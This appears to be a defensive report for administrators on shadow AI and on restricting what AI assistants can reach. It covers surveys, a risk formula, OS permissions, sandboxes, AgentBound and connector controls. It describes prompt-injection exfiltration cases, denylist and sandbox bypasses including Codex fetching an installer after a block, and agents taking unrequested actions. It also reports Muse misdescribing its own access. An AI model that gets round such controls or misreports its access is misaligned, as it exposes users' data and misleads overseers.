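Companies with something to sell paid for most of the recent surveys on this question. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports one by TrustedTech, a technology company. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* covers one by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, and IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* covers one by Neon Cyber, which sells browser security. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, commissioned its own in April 2026. Rowe reports one that the security firm BlackFog commissioned in November 2025.

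| Paid for by | Reported by | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustedTech | Help Net Security | Employees in the US and UK | Nearly one-third would keep using AI despite a ban and possible discipline |
| EisnerAmper | Accounting Today | 1,017 US desk workers with a degree who had worked with AI in the past year | 28.3% would keep using AI under a ban, and 14.5% might |
| PagerDuty | PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at large companies in four countries | 66% of those who had used AI for work had done so while believing that company policy didn't allow it |
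| Neon Cyber | IT Brew | 227 US knowledge workers who use AI at work | 48.3% had knowingly breached an AI policy |
| BlackFog | Rowe | 2,000 people in the US and UK | 63% think it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offers no approved option |

The percentages differ largely because the surveys asked different questions. TrustedTech and EisnerAmper asked what people would do under a ban, and people may act differently once their job is at stake. PagerDuty and Neon Cyber asked about the past, and a single lapse could count as a yes. "AI policy" also covers much more than a ban. For example, someone who pasted a customer's name into an approved chatbot may have breached a policy. PagerDuty gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its full sample, but that covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for leading questions or dishonest answers.

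*Detecting Shadow AI* cites similar results from a much larger survey, a 2025 global study of 48,000 people. In that study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Vendors often quote this figure, but it counts organisations rather than employees, and an organisation is counted even if it suspects only one employee.

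Senior staff seem more likely to use workarounds. TrustedTech found that 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of staff below them. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently. A block that exempts executives may therefore miss some of the heaviest users, who often have access to the most sensitive files.

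Two academic studies describe what people did under a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight participants worked at companies that disallowed generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop to stay out of trouble. The sample is small, and these workers had an unusually strong reason to continue, because without AI they risked falling behind sighted colleagues.

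Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used behavioural data rather than a survey to study the effects of Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT in 2023. The output of Italian software developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, search and network data showed that people made significantly more use of tools for bypassing censorship, such as Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from. The national ban differed from an office ban in that people could install whatever they liked on their own computers and no employer was threatening to discipline them.

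None of these studies measured how many employees get around a technical block on a company laptop, or compared them with similar employees given a restricted assistant instead. An administrator would need that comparison to choose between a ban and a restriction.

### When a ban carries more risk than a restriction

A small calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose an organisation can either ban AI assistants or offer one with restricted capabilities. Let *R* be the expected loss per user of the restricted assistant, and *U* the expected loss per user of unmanaged AI, meaning AI outside the organisation's control. Let *s* be the share of employees who use unmanaged AI under a ban, and *t* the share who use it when the restricted assistant is available.

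Under the ban, employees who comply use no AI and add no risk, so the average loss per employee is *sU*. Under restriction, a share *t* still goes unmanaged and everyone else uses the approved assistant, so the average is (1 − *t*)*R* + *tU*. Restriction carries less risk when

(1 − *t*)*R* + *tU* < *sU*

or, after dividing by *U*, when

*s* > *t* + (1 − *t*)*R*/*U*.

Take invented values of *R* = 10, *U* = 50 and *t* = 5%. The average loss under restriction is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12. Under the ban it is 50*s*, which passes 12 when *s* is above 24%. If more than 24% of employees would evade the ban, restriction is the safer policy on these numbers. The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

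| *R* | *U* | *t* | Restriction carries less risk when *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 36% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 100%, so never |

Approving an assistant helps only if someone then limits what it can do. In the last row, the approved assistant is as dangerous as an unmanaged one. This could happen if the organisation approves configuration D when employees under a ban would only have used a chatbot on their phones.

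EisnerAmper's 28.3% is just above the 24% threshold, but this proves nothing, because the threshold comes from invented values and the survey covered only people who already work with AI. The value of *t* is just as uncertain. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% said they had used AI to work around the limits of company-approved tools, which suggests that 5% may be optimistic for *t*, at least where the approved assistant is poor.

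*U* is also hard to estimate. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security products, that found breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI. Those organisations may have had weaker security in general, so AI may not account for the whole difference. The paper also cites a model of staff using their own AI tools, in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as the baseline. The model's results, like those of the calculation here, depend on the values its makers chose.

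The formula leaves out the value of the assistant's work and the cost of administering either policy. It also assumes that, under restriction, everyone who follows the rules uses the approved assistant. If only 60% of employees used it, 5% used unmanaged AI and the rest used no AI, the threshold would fall from 24% to 17%. How many employees use it depends partly on the employer. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study based on a 2024 survey of Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, found that 41% used chatbots where the employer took no active steps, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged their use and supplied both tools and training. Encouraging use increases the benefit, but it also applies *R* to more people.

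The formula gives *U* the same value under both policies, although the unmanaged users may differ. Someone evading a total ban may only want a chatbot, while someone who bypasses a restricted assistant may want the file access or shell that the organisation withheld. If *U* were 100 instead of 50 under restriction, the threshold would rise to 29%. The formula also puts each employee in a single group, but one person can use both the approved assistant and a personal account. It compares average losses, which can obscure rare, severe ones. An organisation that could not survive one large leak may reasonably choose the policy with the smaller worst case, even if its average loss is higher.

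The formula also assumes that a ban removes all AI risk from employees who comply. AI features in approved programs still carry some risk, so the formula overstates the ban's benefit.

An organisation can combine the two policies by approving one restricted assistant and blocking the rest, using default deny on its laptops and a catalogue on the web. The block then lowers *t* because it closes the easiest routes to unmanaged tools while staff still have an approved one. In the table, a fall in *t* from 20% to 5% lowers the threshold from 36% to 24%. An administrator can also help lower *t* by asking staff what they need before finalising the list, because TrustedTech's respondents said they used unapproved tools when the approved ones didn't meet their needs or when the organisation had supplied none.

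## Limiting access to files and commands

An approved assistant is safer than an unmanaged one only if its limits work. Suppose the accounts department lets its assistant read only the Invoices folder, and someone hides an instruction in an invoice to open the Payroll folder too. The account of the employee using the assistant can open both folders. Whether the payroll files stay private depends on which part of the computer enforces the limit.

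| Where the rule sits | If the hidden line deceives the model | If the harness has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The assistant may open Payroll | No difference, because the harness doesn't apply the rule |
| A check in the harness | The harness refuses | The assistant may open Payroll |
| An operating-system permission for the app | The system refuses, if the permission is narrow enough | The system still refuses |
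| A separate account | The system refuses, unless someone has shared Payroll with that account | The system still refuses |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | Payroll is out of reach | The same, if the harness also runs inside |

The rows run from weakest to strongest, assuming each control is set up properly. But a virtual machine with the whole disk attached protects less than a careful rule in the harness.

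### Instructions and checks in the harness

A line in the standing instructions, such as "read only the Invoices folder", may well prevent some honest mistakes, but it doesn't enforce the limit. A check in the harness does, and it can work very well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, includes one on Open Agent Passport, a system that checks every tool call against a policy before running it. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. This result assumes that nobody has compromised the checking code.

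Many command rules in use are much weaker. A denylist that names `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python script that deletes the same files. The survey also covers ShellSieve, a program in which a language model proposes ways around a denylist and a sandbox runs them to see which work. In tests on 1,709 denylists from GitHub, it found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. In Airlock's demonstration, Codex downloaded an installer after a rule had blocked `winget`. A list of permitted commands is safer, but if it includes Python or any other program that runs scripts, it permits nearly everything the account can do.

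Coding assistants often limit work to one folder, called the working directory. In LM Studio's Bionic, for example, the assistant can search files, edit them and run shell commands within a directory that the user selects, according to Shivam. How strong this limit is depends on what enforces it. If the harness only checks whether the path in each file request is inside the permitted folder, a script that the assistant writes and runs there can still open files elsewhere, such as those in Payroll, because the operating system treats the script as an ordinary program run by the employee. If the operating system confines the assistant's processes and everything they start, it blocks the script's access as well.

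Even a well-written rule can't stop an action that the harness takes before applying it. Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts a project, but Rashidi confirmed in the US national vulnerability database that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted. A second flaw let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user confirmed trust. Patches have closed both flaws, as well as one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker inject commands.

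Researchers demonstrated more vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for demonstrations of unknown flaws. One bug in Codex earned $40,000. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model's output and attacks that required a mode without permission checks, so the flaws affected coding assistants in ordinary use. A contest can't measure how often criminals exploit such flaws. An administrator should install updates promptly and let staff open unfamiliar projects only behind one of the stronger barriers.

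### What privilege management adds

An administrator can also restrict the assistant's program from outside the harness. Endpoint privilege management software removes administrator rights from programs that don't need them. BeyondTrust states that its product can also control which other programs an approved assistant may start, and can stop those programs from inheriting elevated rights. For example, a rule could let the invoice assistant run but stop it from starting a command line or an installer. On Windows, the product can also protect system directories and installed programs from changes.

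The product doesn't monitor activity inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a Windows feature that runs Linux programs, and it can't fully inspect shell commands that run with ordinary user rights. According to Shivam, OpenClaw runs its agent through WSL on Windows, so an organisation could see OpenClaw start and still miss what its agent does. Assistants written for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code, pose another difficulty because several may share one copy of it. BeyondTrust advises installing such tools in fixed locations and writing rules for those paths.

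None of this protects the payroll from an assistant that uses ordinary file access. To protect it, the operating system has to distinguish the employee from the app.

### Files and Folders, and Full Disk Access

macOS has separate privacy rules for each app. Without them, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) points out, a note-taking app would have the same access to a user's email as the mail program. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that an app needs the user's consent before it opens files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or a network volume. The same rules apply to command-line tools, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025).

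The Files and Folders settings list protected locations separately for each app, so a user can allow access to Downloads and refuse it for Documents. This control is still fairly coarse, because if Invoices and Payroll are both inside Documents, allowing access to Documents exposes both. A folder outside the protected locations has only its ordinary file permissions, so most apps the user runs can open it.

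Full Disk Access is a single setting that, according to Shivam, gives an app access to all files on the computer, including the data of Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings. Apple intended it for programs such as backup software, and an app can't grant it to itself. The Eclectic Light Company notes that the setting doesn't override ordinary file permissions, so an assistant with Full Disk Access still can't read a colleague's files if the employee using it can't.

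Users have an incentive to grant Full Disk Access because it is usually the simplest way to fix an app that can't open its files. Until recently, macOS also made it easy to grant. If an app tried to read a protected file, the system refused but added the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that a developer could then send the user to that list and ask them to turn the switch on.

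macOS 27, which Apple calls Golden Gate, protects more data by default. It refuses an app access to data belonging to another developer's apps without asking the user, who can change this in the privacy settings, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. The refusal can look like a missing file, so an assistant might wrongly report that a document doesn't exist. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes a further change that covers a selected group of apps. Its author noticed it when Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, could no longer open the folder that holds a user's Firefox profile.

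### The dispute over Muse

In September 2026, Meta and Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., disagreed about whether these rules had worked. Meta had released Muse, an AI agent with apps for the Mac and iPhone, earlier that month. Aten was testing it on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he kept for trying out agents. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports his account that Muse suggested an article about his decision not to buy the new iPhone, which he had been writing about to a podcast co-host in the Messages app.

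Aten asked how it knew. Muse answered that the Mac app could read incoming notifications but had no access to his chat history. He looked further and found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never given Muse Full Disk Access, which macOS should require before any app can read that database.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without permission, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that Muse could read message content only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and the app's Messages connector. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

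Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's argument in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse doesn't run in a sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked this because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried a confused deputy attack, controlling Terminal in case it had the access his app lacked. But macOS first prompted him for approval, and he thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

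Reece's test makes Meta's account more plausible, but it covers two routes on one Mac and can't establish which permissions were on when Muse read the database, so what happened on Aten's computer remains unresolved. Muse's answer doesn't settle the question either, because a model can explain its access convincingly without having checked it. An administrator who wants to know what an assistant can read should look in the system settings rather than ask the assistant.

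Some people run agents on separate machines for safety, but this protects little if the machine is signed in to the same accounts. Aten's messages were on the Mac mini, so it gave him less separation than might be expected from a dedicated computer.

### Apple's new controls

On 2 October 2026, days after the dispute, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It didn't name Muse. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* quotes Apple as saying that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. Apple added that access to a communication app can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with, and that it expected the risks to grow as agents became more autonomous.

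The new controls, which arrived in the second test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November, also change a second broad permission. In macOS 27.2, a setting called Device Control and Data Access lets an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a 9to5Mac report cited in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). Version 27.3 splits this setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse. System & App Protection Override is for apps that automate other apps, and the user can choose which apps they may control, for instance Mail but not Messages.

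Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) describes further changes. Users can make an app ask each time it needs access, and an indicator appears when one app controls another through the override. Some early testers wanted to hide the indicator for apps they had approved. The system also encourages users to grant access only to the folders or apps that a task needs. But existing permissions stay valid, so an assistant that already has Full Disk Access will keep it until someone turns it off.

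The controls had not shipped by 1 December 2026, when Apple released the third public test version, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gave December as the expected date of the final release. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third version removed some hidden switches that let testers turn off parts of the new protection. The version also made permissions slightly easier to grant, because the button for adding an app now shows apps that have recently requested permission.

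Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that users must approve a list that includes "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data". This blunt warning tells them far more than the old switch did, but it doesn't reduce the access they grant. An employee who wants help with one conversation in Messages may still have to approve an item that also covers the payroll, and permission to read comes with permission to delete. If the assistant then follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, it has the same access as it had under the old switch.

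If the assistant works properly with access to a single folder, the employee can refuse Full Disk Access without losing anything. That depends partly on developers, whom Apple has told to prepare their apps for limited access. Limiting access to Messages may remain difficult. A researcher found an unfinished permission called Private Folders in the first test version, but International Business Times UK reported that nobody yet knew whether it could cover the Messages database. The override setting allows a choice of apps, but a rule that allows Mail doesn't appear to distinguish between drafting a reply and sending it.

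### Separate accounts on Windows

An assistant with its own operating system account starts without access to the employee's private files and gets only what someone shares with it. If the model is deceived or the harness is flawed, the assistant can still reach only what that account can, unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the operating system. System logs can also distinguish the assistant's actions from the employee's, which is impossible when both use one account. BeyondTrust notes that using `sudo` to run the assistant as another user on macOS and Linux can in some cases keep it away from personal files.

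Microsoft is building this arrangement into Windows 11. Shivam describes three parts:

- An agent account is a standard account, without administrator rights, under which an agent runs. It starts with limited permissions and receives the resources that the user explicitly provides.
- An agent workspace is a separate environment for the agent's work, which limits its access to what the user is doing on the desktop.
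- A contained MCP server runs under an agent account too, and can't reach the user's files, settings, credentials or open applications unless someone grants access.

In October 2026, all three were still part of a framework under development, so an organisation couldn't yet treat them as standard protection on its laptops. Windows already had an AI Components settings page on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers with AI hardware. The page lists the models behind built-in features, such as image generation in Paint, and lets users uninstall them. It doesn't list models run through other programs, such as Ollama or OpenClaw, or limit what any agent may do.

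For the invoice task, the employee would share Invoices with the agent account and leave Payroll private. The hidden line could then no longer get the agent into Payroll, but it could still affect the invoices. Each new task may also require sharing another folder, which makes it tempting to share all of Documents once.

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A sandbox can be more restrictive than a user account because it can limit which programs start and what network access they have, as well as which files they can use. Many sandboxes use containers, which give a program its own view of the disk and network but share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, so an attacker who controls it generally needs to exploit another flaw to reach the host.

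A sandbox limits the damage from a flaw in the harness only if the harness runs inside it. If only the commands run in the sandbox while the harness runs under the employee's account, an attacker who exploits a flaw like those in Claude Code's startup gets the employee's access. If the harness runs inside too, the attacker gets whatever is in the sandbox, so saved keys and passwords that the task doesn't need should stay outside.

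Sandboxes have flaws as well. Rashidi cites a since-patched bug in runc, the software that starts containers on many systems, in which a leaked reference to a directory on the host let a specially made container reach the host's files. SandboxEscapeBench, another project in the survey, introduces known weaknesses into containers, such as configuration mistakes and excessive privileges, and capable models found and exploited them. A careless configuration may therefore fail even without a human attacker who knows about containers, though the test doesn't show that models can escape from a container with no known weakness.

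### AgentBound: a manifest for each MCP server

A single sandbox around the whole assistant gives all its tools the same access. The invoice reader and the web browser, for example, would share one set of files and one network connection. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead puts each MCP server in its own container. Many of these servers otherwise run on the employee's computer as part of the assistant's session and inherit all of its privileges.

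AgentBound has two parts. The first is a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and lists the kinds of access it needs, much as an Android app declares its permissions. The vocabulary covers files, system functions such as running commands, the network, devices such as the camera, and a few others such as the clipboard. Reading, writing and deleting files are separate entries. The second part is an engine called AgentBox, which works as follows:

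1. The server's manifest requests, for example, permission to read files.
2. The user chooses the folder to which the permission applies.
3. AgentBox starts the server in a Docker container that contains only that folder, read-only if the user wishes, along with any permitted settings and network addresses.
4. If the assistant asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops the run.

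Bühler and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes documentation for a program. One server reads the code and another fetches web pages. An attacker hides instructions in a tool's description for the model to overwrite every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website. The model may follow them, but the first server can only read the code, and the second can only contact the documentation site.

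The containers need no changes to the servers, but somebody has to write the manifests. The researchers had a language model draft them from each server's code. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000, and could download and process 296. In the drafts, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. Those servers meet two of the three conditions for data theft before anyone combines them with another tool.

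The study's headline figure, that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, doesn't refer to all 296 servers. The researchers sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 servers and asked for corrections. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers:

| Maintainers' response | Servers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted the manifest as correct | 17 |
| Rejected it as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still discussing it | 4 |

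The 80.9% figure is 17 of the 21 servers with a settled answer. Maintainers who replied may also differ from the 71 who didn't, so the figure is a weak estimate for MCP servers in general.

A second, more reliable check compared the drafts with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand after reading the code of 48 servers. With 17 possible permissions per server, the drafts agreed with the handwritten versions on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. Much of that agreement comes from permissions that few servers need, such as the camera, and only 28 of the 48 drafts matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the draft had left out. Under default deny, these omissions would usually make a tool fail until someone corrected the manifest. The other six differences would have granted more access than necessary.

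### Which attacks AgentBound contained

The researchers wrote a malicious server designed to steal an SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key. The researchers then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

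| Collection | Contained | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Four servers from an attack dataset | A maps server and a weather server that secretly switched to an attacker's address | A time server that redirected cryptocurrency payments, and a server open to malicious database commands |
| Ten servers from a security challenge | Six that tried to misuse files, commands or other system resources | Three that attacked the model's reasoning or a fault within the server itself |

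The tenth challenge server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped only the ones that needed forbidden resources. Fourteen servers are too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers wrote the manifests for the challenge servers by hand during testing, and a tester approved the permissions. An employee who encounters a malicious server for the first time may be less careful than the tester about what to allow.

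The slowdown was small. Reading or writing a file, reading a setting or fetching a page took 0.6 milliseconds longer on average on a MacBook Pro and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Debian Linux machine. Starting a server took about 90 to 320 milliseconds longer on the Mac and up to about 430 milliseconds longer on Debian, but a server normally starts once per session.

AgentBound restricts only MCP servers, so a shell built into the assistant's own harness needs a separate control. Its engine depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, and a flaw such as the one in runc could let a server escape its container. The current version enforces detailed limits on files, settings and the network, but it can only allow or block a device such as a camera entirely.

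### Misuse within the permissions

Bühler and colleagues state that AgentBound can't prevent an attack that stays within the manifest. The time server in their test never accessed a forbidden file, but its description told the model to send cryptocurrency transfers through an address the attacker chose. The payment tool then contacted the service it was supposed to contact, so the container couldn't distinguish the transfer from an ordinary payment.

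None of the controls in this section stops an assistant from misusing access it has been given. If it may change files in Invoices, a hidden instruction can make it alter a supplier's bank details there, whether it runs under a separate account, in a container or in a virtual machine. The assistant can also use its permitted access to do things nobody requested. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and found no access-control paper in the survey that addressed this. All the systems in the survey also depend on the policy being correct.

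Narrow permissions reduce the number of files at risk, and approval rules can hold back some actions on the files an assistant can still reach. An administrator can also make changes to files reversible. A project called YoloFS examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Its designers propose holding an agent's changes in a staging area and keeping snapshots, so that a person can inspect and undo them. DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, can save or restore a state in under ten milliseconds. Snapshots can restore invoices that an assistant deletes because of an injected instruction, but they can't recall copies that have already left the computer.

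## Limiting connectors, network destinations and outgoing actions

Keeping data from leaving requires rules about what the assistant may contact and what it may send. Folder limits on the laptop don't cover a mailbox or document library on another company's servers, and they don't stop the assistant from passing on a file it is allowed to read.

### How a service delegates access

An employee who connects ChatGPT to a SharePoint library doesn't hand over a password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the usual exchange, which follows a standard called OAuth:

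1. An administrator makes the connector, which OpenAI calls an app, available to the whole workspace or to certain groups.
2. The employee signs in at the other service, which shows the scopes the assistant is requesting. A scope is a named permission, such as reading files or a calendar.
3. If the employee agrees, the service issues a token, a credential that represents this employee's consent to this app.
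4. OpenAI's platform attaches the token to each later request, and the service checks what the token and the employee's own rights allow before it answers.

OpenAI keeps the token out of the text the model reads, which makes the token harder to steal through prompt injection. But an attacker seldom needs the token itself, because the platform attaches it to the model's requests.

The service never gives the assistant more than the employee could open, but that may be far more than the employee knows about. Suppose someone in the personnel department meant to share a salary spreadsheet with three colleagues but shared it with the whole company. Nobody in accounts has ever looked for it, but when an employee there asks the assistant about bonuses, the connector's search may find it, and SharePoint will correctly allow access. The error is in the sharing settings, so an administrator should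 correct those before switching the connector on, or keep the connector away from the sites concerned.

In a white paper on SharePoint, Microsoft distinguishes federated connectors, which fetch a file when somebody asks for it, from synced connectors, which copy files into the AI supplier's index. With a synced connector, a person who has lost access to a file may still get answers from it until the next update. OpenAI updates its synced apps hourly. A federated connector checks permissions at the time of the request, but the content still leaves the organisation's Microsoft 365 environment.

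An employee could also connect a company library to a personal ChatGPT account. An organisation can prevent this by claiming its email domain with OpenAI, which then refuses to link accounts at that domain to any workspace the organisation hasn't approved.

### Separate grants for reading and writing

If the accounts assistant can read the mailbox but not send from it, a hidden instruction in an invoice can't make it forward anything by email. If it can also send, such an instruction may make it email customers and colleagues in the employee's name. When a single permission covers both reading and sending, an employee who only needs the assistant to read email also gives an attacker a way to send it.

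OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels that a user may see for an app:

| Level | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | Runs without asking | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs without asking if low-risk | Runs without asking if low-risk; otherwise ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
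| Allow all actions | Runs without asking | Runs without asking, if the app supports the action |

Actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase. The standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus don't include the last level, but it may be available for an individual app or account.

These levels determine when ChatGPT asks. In a separate setting, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can enable an app's read actions, its write actions, or only some of each. Enabling all read actions also turns on the automatic addition of future ones. If the supplier later adds a read action that exports a whole mailbox, users get it without review. Administrators can instead keep new actions off until someone enables them.

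The settings cover less than their names suggest. OpenAI warns that limits on an app's direct actions don't necessarily apply to data the app has already synced. The controls for custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex, which has its own managed settings. Lowering an app's permission level also doesn't revoke the access an employee granted at the connected service, so an employee who has finished with a connector should disconnect the account.

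### One SharePoint file and four assistants

A company may already have rules attached to its documents and expect any assistant to follow them. On 18 May 2026, Microsoft tested whether assistants do so, using its own Copilot and three competitors: ChatGPT Enterprise with GPT 5.5 Thinking, Gemini Enterprise with automatic model selection, and Claude Enterprise with Opus 4.7. Microsoft gave each assistant the same prompt, which named and linked to a file and asked for a summary, and varied the protection on the file.

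A sensitivity label marks a document, for example as confidential, and can also encrypt it. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a rule about what may be done with sensitive data. The policy in this test prohibited Copilot from processing the file.

| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
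| User has access; no label or sensitive data | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Sensitive data, no label | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Sensitive data, label, DLP policy against Copilot | Blocked | Read | Read | Read |
| Encrypting label; user has access | Read | Not decrypted | Not decrypted | Not decrypted |
| Encrypting label, DLP policy against Copilot | Blocked | Not decrypted | Not decrypted | Decrypted a "content preview" |
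| Encrypting label that restricts extraction; file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised | Not applicable | Summarised |
| Site limited to certain groups; user outside them | No access | No access | No access | Summary from search metadata |

Microsoft was testing its own product against competitors, in a document that also recommends Copilot. It used one prompt and doesn't report how many times it ran the test. The policy in the fourth row was written to block Copilot. The result shows that such a policy doesn't cover other assistants, which matters to a company that relies on it, but the competitors didn't violate a rule that applied to them.

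Encryption prevented the three competitors from reading files when they used the SharePoint connector normally, but it also prevented users from getting summaries they were entitled to. Microsoft doesn't explain why Claude could preview an encrypted file in one condition but not in the other. The Excel result came from add-ins working on a file that was already open, so Excel had presumably decrypted it for the user.

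Limiting a site to named groups worked better across the four products. None of them opened the file for a user outside the groups, although Claude revealed that the file existed and described it from search data. With a weaker setting that only hides a site from search, all four could still find files the user had recently worked with. For the misplaced salary spreadsheet, an administrator should therefore limit the site to named groups.

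### Approved domains that accept anyone's uploads

An assistant that runs code can open network connections without a connector. The common control is a domain allowlist, which blocks every network destination not on the list. In Claude Code, for example, all outgoing traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy that forwards requests to approved addresses and blocks the rest, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. When Willison examined the sandbox in which Claude runs code for chat users, its allowlist contained Anthropic's services, GitHub and software package registries.

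Each of those entries has a sensible purpose, but a domain identifies a service, and anyone may have an account there. If the service accepts uploads, an assistant can send a company's files to an attacker's account without contacting an unapproved address.

In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude collect data its user had access to and send it to the attacker's account, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. The attack needed network access, which was on by default in certain plans. The data went to Anthropic's own programming interface, which TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* notes was among the approved domains.

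Anthropic at first dismissed the report as a "model safety" issue that its vulnerability programme didn't cover, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. On 30 October, after public discussion, it accepted the finding as a valid security issue. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that network access could let data out.

The weakness reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work. *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* (The Decoder) reports that PromptArmor documented a theft of user files two days after the preview went live, and that the underlying flaw was known before Cowork existed. Cowork also limited traffic to a list of domains by default, and Anthropic's interface was again on the list, as Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork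 Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to Apostol (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Both cases are demonstrations by researchers.

Allowlists can also fail through software errors. Vulnerability researcher Aonan Guan described two ways past Claude Code's network sandbox and complained that Anthropic had patched one silently. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) warned that an attacker could combine such a flaw with prompt injection to steal data. A list of approved commands can also allow too much, like the one that let `ping` run in Claude Code without approval. Updates fix these errors, but they don't help when the proxy works as designed and the approved service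 lets anyone store files.

### Fixing the account, the operation and the data

A narrower rule can say more than where a request may go. The examples below are invented.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Upload to a stranger's account | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The assistant may contact the file service | Allowed | Anything the service accepts |
| Domain and account | Only through the company's account | Refused | The assistant makes a company file public |
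| Domain, account and operation | Only to add files to one private folder | Refused | It adds a file that people with access to the folder shouldn't see |
| Domain, account, operation and type of data | Only to add approved invoices to that folder | Refused | It adds an approved invoice with an error in it |

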